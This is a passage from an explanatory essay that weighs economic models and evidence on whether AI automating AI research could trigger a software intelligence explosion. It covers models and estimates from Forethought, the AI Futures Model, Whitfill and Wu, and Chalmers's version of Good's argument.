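Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a similar model to ask how much faster a fixed research budget would produce progress if AI improved. He calls this gain the "marginal returns to intelligence", a phrase he takes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. For small improvements, the return equals the share of research spending that goes to machines. If that share is a third, making machines 1% more productive speeds up progress by about a third of 1%. The return falls as machines improve, because people then account for more of the spending.

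The next table shows the most that unlimited machine productivity could achieve, with σ at 0.5 and machines starting with a third of spending.

| Share of current human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum increase in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Even the first row may be too optimistic, because research machines include telescopes and centrifuges, which smarter software doesn't directly replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, making it infinitely productive at them speeds up progress by 44%.

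Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," with millions of AI systems working many times faster than people. Benjamin Jones calculates that these geniuses would have to take over more than about half of current human research tasks to make progress ten times faster. If they took over 80%, being about ten times as productive as today's machines would be enough. They would come closest to this in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. These figures describe immediate effects, which would shrink as research became harder.

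Benjamin Jones's results look more pessimistic than Tadepalli's, but the ceiling on research has the same form in both models. Jones calculates how high the ceiling is after a given amount of automation, while Tadepalli asks whether continuing automation raises it fast enough.

Both depend heavily on σ. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones had earlier studied how a team's output depends on who is in it, across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found that team members were complements in every field, with a typical σ of about 0.5. At that value, two researchers with qualities of 1 and 9 produce only as much as two researchers who each have a quality of 1.8. This is direct evidence against efficiency units, at least within teams. It doesn't show how well AI can substitute for people, and Tadepalli reports that no estimate of that exists. He took his value of 0.61 from a model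 of the whole economy.

Benjamin Jones also argues more informally for a low σ. Inverting the matrix for a large statistical regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economics has not sped up by nearly as much.

### Ideas that weaker researchers never reach

In the task models, weaker researchers stay useful because every new idea requires some routine work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, instead assume that ideas differ in difficulty. They compare AI agents to robots picking apples. A robot may work quickly and find low apples that people have missed, but it can't reach the high ones, so it has nothing left to do once it has picked the low ones.

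Suppose agents can reach 60% of the ideas that would improve some algorithm, and that one agent finds ideas as fast as one person does. The table shows the effect of adding more agents or more people.

| Number working | Ideas found by people | Ideas found by agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |

One agent is as good as one person, but two agents are worse than two people, and no number of agents is as good as three people. A single value of q therefore can't describe an agent, because an agent's worth relative to a person depends on how many agents have already worked on the problem.

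In March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated from the evidence that agents could improve leading algorithms by as much as a week to a month of professional work would. Running the agents again would not double that improvement. In one experiment, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend two days trying about 700 changes to the training of a small language model. About 20 helped, and together they made training about 11% faster. Karpathy had missed these improvements himself, but described them as real rather than groundbreaking.

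In a public contest to train a similar model as quickly as possible, people devised a training method that cut the time by 21%, while two changes by AI systems each cut it by about 1%. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they introduced their method early in the contest, when there was more left to improve.

The model predicts that each new generation of agents will cause a burst of progress that soon fades. Developers should use agents first, because they are cheap, and return to human researchers once the easy ideas run out. The agents leave fewer ideas to find, but people still find the same percentage of what remains each month. Progress may still look smooth, since companies often release new AI models and human discoveries can open up new ideas for agents.

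Cunningham and Shetty, unlike Tadepalli, assume that agents are plentiful, so their model has no efficiency condition. In their model, AI progress can sustain itself if each generation's discoveries extend the next generation's reach by more than the previous generation's did. Whether this happens depends on how many undiscovered ideas lie just beyond the agents' current reach. If there are many, a small gain in ability leads to enough discoveries to produce a larger gain. If most of the remaining improvements need much deeper insight, each generation gains less than the last, however many copies of it developers run.

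## More AI copies versus more capable AI systems

Once AI systems do the research that improves AI software, each improvement can strengthen the research workforce in two ways. More efficient inference lets the same computers run more copies of a model, which adds to headcount L in the idea production function. More efficient training lets a developer get a more capable model from the same training compute, which adds to quality q. If this feedback keeps accelerating progress on a fixed stock of hardware, it produces a software intelligence explosion.

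Developers can use a gain in training efficiency to run more copies of a model or to build a more capable one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example of each. OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly made the model cheaper and faster, while its move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 made it more capable. Developers are usually more excited by gains in capability, and they tend to use their most powerful model in their own work, which suggests they value capability more than extra copies. This may be partly because people can supervise only so many copies, a limit that would matter less in fully automated research.

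The number of copies could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In AI research tests lasting up to eight hours, models generated about 500,000 tokens per attempt. If that counts as one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands.

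This assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will cost no more to run than today's models. Forethought's report warns that expert-level systems might at first need thousands of seconds to do the thinking an expert does in one. Ten million of them would then do only as much work as a few thousand people.

### How wrong can the proportionality assumption be?

Chan and colleagues assume that research input rises in proportion to software quality. This follows from arithmetic when better software is used to run more copies, because halving the compute each copy needs lets the same computers run twice as many. When it is used to make each AI more capable, the assumption is a guess, as they acknowledge. Doubling training efficiency might make each AI researcher worth two of the old ones, but it might also make it worth 1.1 or ten.

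To see how much the guess matters, let s be the sum of the headcount and quality feedbacks, ν + ξ, so that growth accelerates if

λs > β

Each doubling of software quality multiplies research input by 2^s. Chan and colleagues set s to 1, so research input also doubles. With their λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01, acceleration only requires s to exceed 1.01/1.40, or about 0.72, which means research input has to grow by a factor of more than 2^0.72, or about 1.65, with each doubling of software quality.

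The table shows the effect of other multiples. Chan and colleagues calculate the 17 months in the fifth row by assuming that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency. The other rows use the same method.

| Research input after each doubling of software quality | Change in growth rate per doubling | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
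|---|---|---|
| × 1.25 | −32% | never |
| × 1.5 | −12% | never |
| × 1.65 | about zero | never |
| × 1.75 | +9% | 51 months |
| × 2 (Chan and colleagues) | +31% | 17 months |
| × 3 | +131% | 7 months |

An explosion could therefore still occur if the assumption is somewhat too optimistic, but it could take much longer. Lowering the multiple from 2 to 1.75 triples the time.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work and the need to coordinate should keep the speedup below a factor of two. Researchers may sometimes help each other enough to outweigh these problems. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may instead have come from the rapid growth in computing power over the same period.

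The required multiple equals 2^(1/r), where r is λ/β, so it depends on λ only through that ratio. If λ were 0.75 and the ratio stayed the same, the multiple would still be 1.65, but progress would take 30 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast.

Chan and colleagues set both exponents by averaging Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Ho and Whitfill had only average rates of software progress, so they assumed steady progress in each field, which makes λ and β hard to estimate separately.

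The ratio r is also uncertain. Its central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the widest of the three 90% intervals runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The required multiple is 6.2 at the low end of that interval and 1.3 at the high end. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.2, lies entirely above 1. At the low end of that interval, the required multiple is 1.9, just below the 2 that Chan and colleagues assume.

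### Training efficiency and the number of copies

These estimates of r measure how quickly the compute needed to train a model to a given level has fallen, but the number of copies depends on the compute needed to run the model. The two are related but need not fall at the same rate.

Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of its training data, and developers usually get the best results by increasing both together. If a better algorithm needs only a quarter of the training compute to reach the same performance, the developer may be able to use a model half the size, trained on half the data. The compute needed to run a model depends mainly on its size, so the developer can run twice as many copies rather than four times as many. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a later report by Tom Davidson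 and Thomas Houlden, puts the increase in copies at two to four times.

Doubling training efficiency would then allow between 1.4 and 2 times as many copies. Since 1.65 falls inside this range, we can't determine from the averages that Chan and colleagues use whether extra copies alone would be enough for an explosion.

The historical record is not much clearer. In image recognition, OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15 months. For language models, Forethought cites a doubling time of about eight months for training efficiency and 3.6 months for the number of tokens a dollar buys in its March 2025 report. But a dollar also buys more tokens when hardware gets cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. Forethought settles on a doubling time of six months for both kinds of efficiency.

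In practice, better software would probably bring both more copies and greater capability. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a million-fold increase in effective training compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software) might bring 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A million-fold increase is about 20 doublings. If all of it came from software and every doubling had to multiply research input by 1.65, research input would have to rise about 21,000-fold. The extra copies and speed provide a factor of 4,000, so greater capability would have to make each copy at least 5.3 times as productive for the same amount of thinking.

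### Estimates that count AI becoming smarter

Forethought's two reports instead count a capability gain as one doubling of software if it raises AI's research output as much as doubling the number of copies would. Research input then rises in proportion to software by definition. This moves the uncertainty to how many such doublings have taken place. An r calculated from training efficiency has to be multiplied by s, the number of doublings of copies that each doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to.

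The March report starts from historical estimates of r by Epoch AI. The most relevant is 1.4 for training efficiency in computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Others run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The report then raises r by up to a factor of two for capability gains, and by up to another factor of two for improvements on top of better training, such as fine-tuning. That gives an r of about 1 to 4. The report lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers in this scenario have no additional hardware.

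Forethought's August 2025 report gives a number for each adjustment.

| Step | Median r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI smarter (doubles r) | 2.8 |
| AI also improves after its initial training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger computers for which to invent new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI research becomes fully automatic | 1.2 |

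The final estimate has a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and the report puts the chance that progress initially accelerates at about 60%.

Doubling r for smarter AI means that each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of the number of copies, or four times as many researchers. The evidence for doubling r is thin. Small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying r by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. The report used 2, giving the experiments more weight.

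Because the later steps all change r by a fixed proportion, it is easy to see how much depends on this choice:

| Factor for smarter AI | Final median r |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 1.7 (machine-learning experiments) | 1.0 |
| 2 (the report's choice) | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (human productivity) | 1.5 |

Under these adjustments, each doubling of training efficiency has to be worth about 3.2 times as many researchers for progress to accelerate. This is almost twice the multiple of 1.65 that follows from the averages in Chan and colleagues. The result for the machine-learning experiments is almost exactly at the threshold.

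An appendix considers the case where AI copies become more numerous but not more capable. It lowers r from 1.4 to about 1, because training gains don't translate fully into running efficiency, then raises it to between 1 and 2 to account for methods that make finished models cheaper to run. The report concludes from this that more copies could probably cause an explosion without any gain in capability. But the appendix leaves out the last three steps of the main estimate, which lower r by about 70%. Applying them gives an r between 0.3 and 0.6, so on the report's own adjustments an explosion depends on AI becoming more capable.

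The August report also distinguishes copies from faster thinking when it estimates the first effect of full automation. In its example, each researcher is replaced with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. In a simple version of its model, with a λ of 0.6 and half of progress coming from experiments rather than thinking, the 30-fold increase in copies speeds up progress 2.8 times. The 30-fold increase in thinking speed isn't subject to the penalty for parallel work, so it speeds up progress 5.5 times. Once the simulation of further progress begins, though, the model converts every improvement into parallel copies, so the full penalty applies to better AI systems from then on.

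The low λ makes progress accelerate more slowly than in the calculation by Chan and colleagues. With an r of 2.5, software has to double about five times before its rate of progress doubles, compared with 2.6 times in their calculation, even though their r is only 1.4. The August report gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into the same period.

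### Where quality enters a chain of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues treat AI capability and the efficiency of training algorithms as separate variables. They can then write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product:

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Both responses are elasticities, and their product is the quality feedback ξ. Inference compute stays fixed, so AI researchers improve without becoming more numerous.

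The quality of AI researchers matters because it affects total research effort. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, a 1% increase in capability raises that effort by about γ% multiplied by the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, where γ is the exponent on capability in Cunningham and colleagues' count of effective AI researchers. A better model therefore adds little to total research effort when AI does only a small part of the research, and more as that part grows.

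To quantify the condition, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling a model's training compute raises its score by about 4.5 points on average, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. With r at about 1, acceleration then requires each extra point to raise research effort by at least 15%.

Their figures can also be used to check the proportionality assumption. A 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson on how far extra inference compute can make up for less training implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 on this scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would then make each copy worth between 2.0 and 3.9 of the old ones. The lower value matches Chan and colleagues' assumption, and the upper one is close to the factor of four in Forethought's August report. This is weak confirmation, because γ comes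 from combining two studies that used different tasks and generations of models, and neither measured research.

Even the higher γ would not be enough today unless AI accounted for much of the research budget. With γ at 0.3 and r at 1, companies would have to spend more than half of the budget on running AI researchers, and they don't publish how much they actually spend on this.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate the response from productivity reports. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, well short of 15%. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, and they think the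 fourfold gain is probably an overestimate.

This conclusion depends on averaging over a period of rapid change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably increasing.

The threshold is also uncertain, because the r of about 1 depends on algorithmic efficiency and research input both tripling each year. One estimate they cite, which covers improvements at every stage of development, puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year. If research input still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below their estimate of 9%. But research input may also be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

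In a note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain step. Their finding doesn't contradict the result of Chan and colleagues, because the finding concerns AI that assists human researchers, while the condition that r exceeds 1 applies after AI has taken over all of the research.

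### Why experiments are needed

Ho and Whitfill doubt that more analysis of historical data would settle the value of r. Their estimate is about 1.9 when they measure research input on language models by counting papers, but just under 1 when they use OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers. Neither measure covers all the relevant research. Language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, so counting language papers misses some of the research behind these models. The OpenAI data leave out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate of r.

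Historical data are a particularly poor guide to gains in capability, because some algorithms, including the transformer design behind modern language models, help much more when training compute is large. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. In that example, better algorithms appear to raise capability in proportion while compute keeps growing, but they soon have no effect if it stops. Real algorithms may be less limited than this. Developers may have found methods that suit larger computers simply because they expected to have them.

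Ho and Whitfill also point out that most models of an intelligence explosion make AI systems more numerous, although people usually imagine them becoming smarter. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably achieve very little. It is unclear which way this biases r. Greater intelligence may help research much more than extra copies do, which would raise r. But if research is also supposed to produce intelligence, that output may have grown much more slowly than training efficiency, which would lower r.

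Experiments that change one thing at a time could show, for instance, how much of the progress in software came from better training data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Using AI agents instead of people would make this cheaper. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

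Cunningham and colleagues want to measure quality directly, with a randomized trial of how much productivity rises with AI capability. A company could assign each of its teams either an older or a newer model and compare the research they complete. Varying the number of copies in the same trial would show how many copies of the older model match one copy of the newer one, if any number can.

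## Research judgement when experiments are limited

When something other than staff limits the number of experiments, the quality of researchers matters more and their number matters less. In AI research, that limit is often computing power, because testing an idea usually means training a model.

Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 training runs a month, its staff already use all of it, and 10 of the runs produce an improvement. If the laboratory increases its staff tenfold, it still does 100 runs and gets 10 improvements. If the existing staff instead learn to choose better experiments, and the success rate rises from 10% to 20%, the same computers produce 20 improvements.

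Progress in this example is the number of experiments multiplied by their average value. In the idea production function, that gives

dA/dt = δ min(cL, K) v A^(1−β)

where c is the number of experiments each researcher can carry out, K is the number the computers allow, and v is the average value of an experiment. Once cL exceeds K, the exponent on headcount falls to zero while the exponent on v stays at 1. If v rises by ξ% when technology improves by 1%, growth accelerates only if ξ is above β. With β at 0.5, each doubling of software quality would have to make the average experiment more than 41% more valuable.

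Only the ability to choose, design and interpret experiments raises v. Someone who writes code twice as fast raises c, which does no more good than hiring a second person. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so choosing better experiments can raise progress at most tenfold in this laboratory unless the successes themselves become more valuable.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, separates these two kinds of quality in its AI Futures Model. Coding labour carries out experiments. "Research taste" is skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model first combines coding labour and computing power into experiment throughput, and then sets

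research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Software improves in proportion to research effort, with the usual penalty for difficulty.

Coding labour faces two limits. Its parallelization exponent is about 0.5, so four times as many coders do only twice as much useful work. It also complements computing power, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so even unlimited coding labour speeds up research by only a finite factor. The modellers' 90% range for that factor is 2 to about 200, so this second limit could be tight or hardly matter. Research taste faces neither limit. Doubling it doubles the rate of progress, so its θ is 1 in the notation used here. Forethought's simulation instead applies the full penalty to gains in capability.

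In the model, a researcher's taste is the value they get from each experiment they select. The median researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. Taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation multiplies it by about 1.5. A survey gave some support to this constant multiple within the human range, but it had only 12 responses.

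In the model, an AI system's research taste rises as a power of its effective training compute. The modellers had no direct data on AI research taste, so they estimated its growth from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures.

An AI's research taste makes little difference to a company at first, because the AI replaces only the judgement of researchers with worse taste. Under the model's distribution of taste among researchers, an AI with median taste raises the company's average taste by about 12%, while one that matches the top researcher raises it 3.4-fold. The average may be the wrong measure, though, because if a few exceptional people already set the direction for everyone else, an AI with median taste adds less than 12%.

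The modellers expect AI to automate coding before it matches the best human judgement. Their milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. After that, computing power for experiments runs short, so better coding matters less and less and progress depends increasingly on research taste.

The modellers call the extreme case a taste-only singularity, in which taste improves fast enough to keep accelerating progress without more computing power or better coding. This requires ξ > β, the same condition as for the laboratory. With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, the median case does not meet this condition. Each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, which implies that ξ is about 79% of β. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time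 than the last.

That 38% depends heavily on how quickly AI taste improves and on extrapolating far beyond any human researcher. The constant multiple implies a taste of about 50 at nine standard deviations above the median. The model includes an upper limit on taste, but nobody has evidence about how an AI at that level would select experiments.

These figures come from the December 2025 version of the model. The AI Futures Project updated it in August 2026 and reported slightly shorter timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a later update that shortened them again.

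Research taste matters less if computing power keeps growing. In the December version's median simulation, superintelligence still arrives about five years after an automated coder, partly because the supply of computing power increases. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with deliberately conservative assumptions. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035 if computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates. Its author suspects that these trends would produce extremely powerful AI even without full coding automation or superhuman research taste.

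### Can research labour replace computing power?

Whether extra AI researchers would run out of useful experiments depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. More labour might help a company design smaller experiments, or discard bad ideas before testing them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this substitution using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

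Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If a company can easily replace researchers with computing power, it should respond by using far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how much the ratio of research compute to staff rose when wages rose relative to the price of compute.

One version of the estimate counts all computing power used for research. The other counts how many experiments the company could run with that computing power at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each such experiment needs more computing power, so a company can have more computing power every year without being able to run more of these experiments.

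| | Total research compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated σ (standard error) | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Relationship with labour | easy substitutes | near-perfect complements |
| Condition for a software explosion | λ > β | β < 0 |

The second estimate is negative, which their model doesn't allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The conditions in the last row assume fixed hardware and AI that can fully replace human researchers. In the first column, the number of AI researchers can rise with software quality, and the ordinary threshold applies. In the second, extra researchers soon have no experiments to run. Progress then accelerates only if ideas become easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If ideas did become easier to find, even a fixed team of humans would have produced an explosion.

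Neither estimate is strong. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the second estimate depends entirely on whether staff numbers moved with relative wages when training compute is held constant. It therefore provides little direct evidence of how companies traded people for experiments.

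The standard error of the first estimate also understates its uncertainty. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but when σ is below 1, extra labour alone can't sustain an explosion. The lower estimate is also close to the 0.87 in the AI Futures Model.

Whitfill and Wu's model treats all researchers as equally good, so better judgement could still help even under the pessimistic result. In the second version, the number of useful experiments depends on how far researchers can extrapolate from small ones. If a run at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size run, the company can do a thousand times as many. The model holds this ability constant. Better software might instead improve it, with each 1% improvement letting AI researchers extrapolate from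 experiments ξ% smaller. In that case, with plentiful labour and σ at zero, growth accelerates if λξ is above β, even though adding copies has no effect.

Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to large ones. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, but small experiments may reveal little about which methods work at the frontier. AI researchers might also make experiments cheaper, move to approaches that need less computing power, or find improvements that need no experiments at all.

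### How well AI systems judge research

The best evidence that AI can predict which ideas will work comes from a fairly narrow task. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models and human experts could tell which of two published ideas with the same goal had scored better on benchmarks. On language-processing research, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on earlier pairs and able to look up related papers chose correctly 64% of the time. Human experts chose correctly 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Frontier models without this training also did no better than guessing, so the skill seems to have come from the training.

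Chan and colleagues cite this result and a report from Anthropic that its AI systems are sometimes better than human experts at judging which next step in a project is worth taking. The second finding is closer to everyday research, but Anthropic was assessing its own models.

Models do worse when they judge whole research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then tested whether newer models could tell which of two proposals a researcher had preferred. The benchmark has 92 pairs, all with clearly different scores. Other researchers agreed with the recorded preference about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and every other model was within the range expected from guessing.

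Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it used more computing power for reasoning, so an AI laboratory may be able to improve its models' judgement somewhat by letting them reason longer about each choice. One of the models' mistakes was to favour proposals that closely answered the original prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this.

Wen and colleagues' benchmark compares predictions with experimental results, while TASTE, by Baig and colleagues, compares them with expert opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE to see which were better, so a model with better judgement than the experts could get a low score.

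There is less evidence about complete projects. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that generated its own ideas, tested them and wrote up the results. Reviewers accepted one of its papers for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though Chan and colleagues caution that workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference. Acceptance also doesn't show how well the system chose its experiments, since reviewers see the finished paper and not the experiments the system decided against.

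### Pooling many judgements

A larger staff can also improve the choice of experiments, because many people can evaluate each proposal before anyone runs it. Suppose the laboratory chooses between two proposals for each of its 100 runs, and each proposal has a 10% chance of success. Exactly one proposal would succeed in 18% of pairs, and both would succeed in 1%. The table shows what happens if each judge identifies the better proposal 62% of the time, independently of the others, and the laboratory follows the majority.

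| Judges | Correct choices when one proposal would succeed | Improvements per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 50% | 10 |
| 1 | 62% | 12 |
| 3 | 68% | 13 |
| 11 | 80% | 15 |
| 101 | 99% | 19 |

With 101 judges, the laboratory gets nearly twice as many improvements as it would by choosing at random, even though no judge is especially good. A larger staff could also suggest more proposals. With ten proposals for each run instead of two, perfect selection would raise the success rate to 65%. So extra researchers can still help when experiments are limited, if having more of them leads to better choices about which experiments to run.

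The result depends on the judges making different mistakes. If they all share a misconception that leads them to the wrong proposal a quarter of the time, the majority can be right at most 75% of the time. This is a bigger problem for copies of one AI model than for people with different training.

Human researchers' judgements may be independent enough for pooling them to help. Before any discussion, the researchers in the TASTE study agreed with each other only 53% of the time, about as often as two independent judges who are each right 62% of the time would. But 53% is so close to chance that the researchers' opinions might instead contain almost no information, in which case averaging more of them would barely help.

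Discussion did not clearly improve agreement. After pairs of researchers talked through their disagreements, agreement with the other pair rose from 59% to 68% for judgements made with strong confidence, but fell from 53% to 49% for all judgements. Baig and colleagues got a useful signal by keeping only the confident judgements, but a laboratory that did the same would have to disregard most of its staff's judgements.

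Some results are also impossible to predict from existing knowledge. If even an ideal judge could identify the better proposal only 70% of the time, the laboratory would get at most about 14 improvements from its 100 runs, whether it hired more judges or better ones. To do better, it would need information that only further experiments can provide. Researchers also learn judgement by seeing which experiments succeed, so a shortage of computing power can slow their learning as well as the testing of ideas.

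## Whether gains in quality can keep producing further gains

Better AI researchers could get more out of limited computing power, and the software they produced could make them better researchers still. Whether this loop keeps accelerating depends on ξ, the percentage rise in researcher quality that a 1% rise in technology brings. The explosion threshold treats ξ as constant, but nobody has observed ξ over a wide range of technology levels. People have argued since the 1960s about whether such feedback would continue far beyond human ability.

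### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument gives a reason to expect another improvement, but not to expect later improvements to be as large as earlier ones.

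Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of Good's idea, divides the argument into three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise allows for "defeaters", such as a war or a decision not to build these systems.

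Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which engineers could eventually emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise requires a method of creating AI that people can easily improve. A learning algorithm probably qualifies, but biological reproduction doesn't. Brain emulation by itself doesn't qualify either, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy smarter than the original.

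The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that a designer's skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion to its intelligence. Suppose people build an AI that is 10% more intelligent than they are and 10% better at designing AI. It can then build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations, intelligence has risen a hundredfold. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting level. Chalmers considers diminishing returns like these perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument, but he points out that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

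### The thesis as a condition on ξ and β

With a fixed number of researchers and quality equal to A^ξ, technology grows at a rate proportional to A^(θξ − β), and quality grows ξ times as fast. If every generation takes the same time to design, each one improves on the last by at least as large a percentage as before only when

θξ ≥ β

With θ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, ξ has to be at least 3.2. At exactly 3.2, the gains are proportionate and quality grows exponentially at a constant rate. The growth rate rises only if the gains are more than proportionate or the generations get shorter.

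The condition also shows that the thesis is partly a claim about how hard AI is to improve. A designer who is 10% better than the previous one may still produce a smaller improvement, because the easier improvements have already been made.

### Intelligence has no natural unit

Suppose each generation of AI researchers does twice as much research as the one before. A test that awards one point per doubling might give four successive generations scores of 10, 11, 12 and 13. Research output rises by 100% each generation, but the scores rise by only 10%, 9% and 8%, so returns appear to diminish when measured by the test. Chalmers acknowledges that rescaling the measure in this way can make his argument fail, and he restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence.

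*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the real example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating and exponentially in their odds of winning. Both descriptions hold because an Elo rating is a logarithm of a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. It is unclear which description is better.

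Measuring quality by research output solves part of the problem because it gives "proportional" a definite meaning. The product θξ doesn't depend on the scale chosen for q, because replacing q with its square halves θ and doubles ξ. But an explosion in this kind of quality means only that AI gets better at improving AI. Chalmers leaves open how far other abilities, such as solving social problems, would rise with it.

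Some measures can also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. When the system stops making mistakes, that time becomes infinite, but the system's accuracy has only reached 100%.

### What happens if ξ falls

If ξ varies, the threshold applies separately at each level of technology. With headcount constant, a 1% rise in technology changes the growth rate by (θξ − β)%. Growth speeds up while ξ is above β/θ and slows once it falls below. In the table, ξ starts at 4 and falls by 0.2 with each doubling of technology.

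| Technology level | Year | ξ | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.25% |
| 4 | 80 | 3.6 | 2.3% |
| 16 | 132 | 3.2 | 2.9% |
| 64 | 183 | 2.8 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 263 | 2.4 | 1.25% |
| 1,024 | 452 | 2.0 | 0.4% |

If ξ had stayed at 4, technology would have become infinite after 133 years. Instead, growth peaks at only 2.9% a year, at almost exactly that time. The next doubling of technology still makes each researcher more than eight times as good, but growth slows because this no longer offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

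### Thorstad's objections

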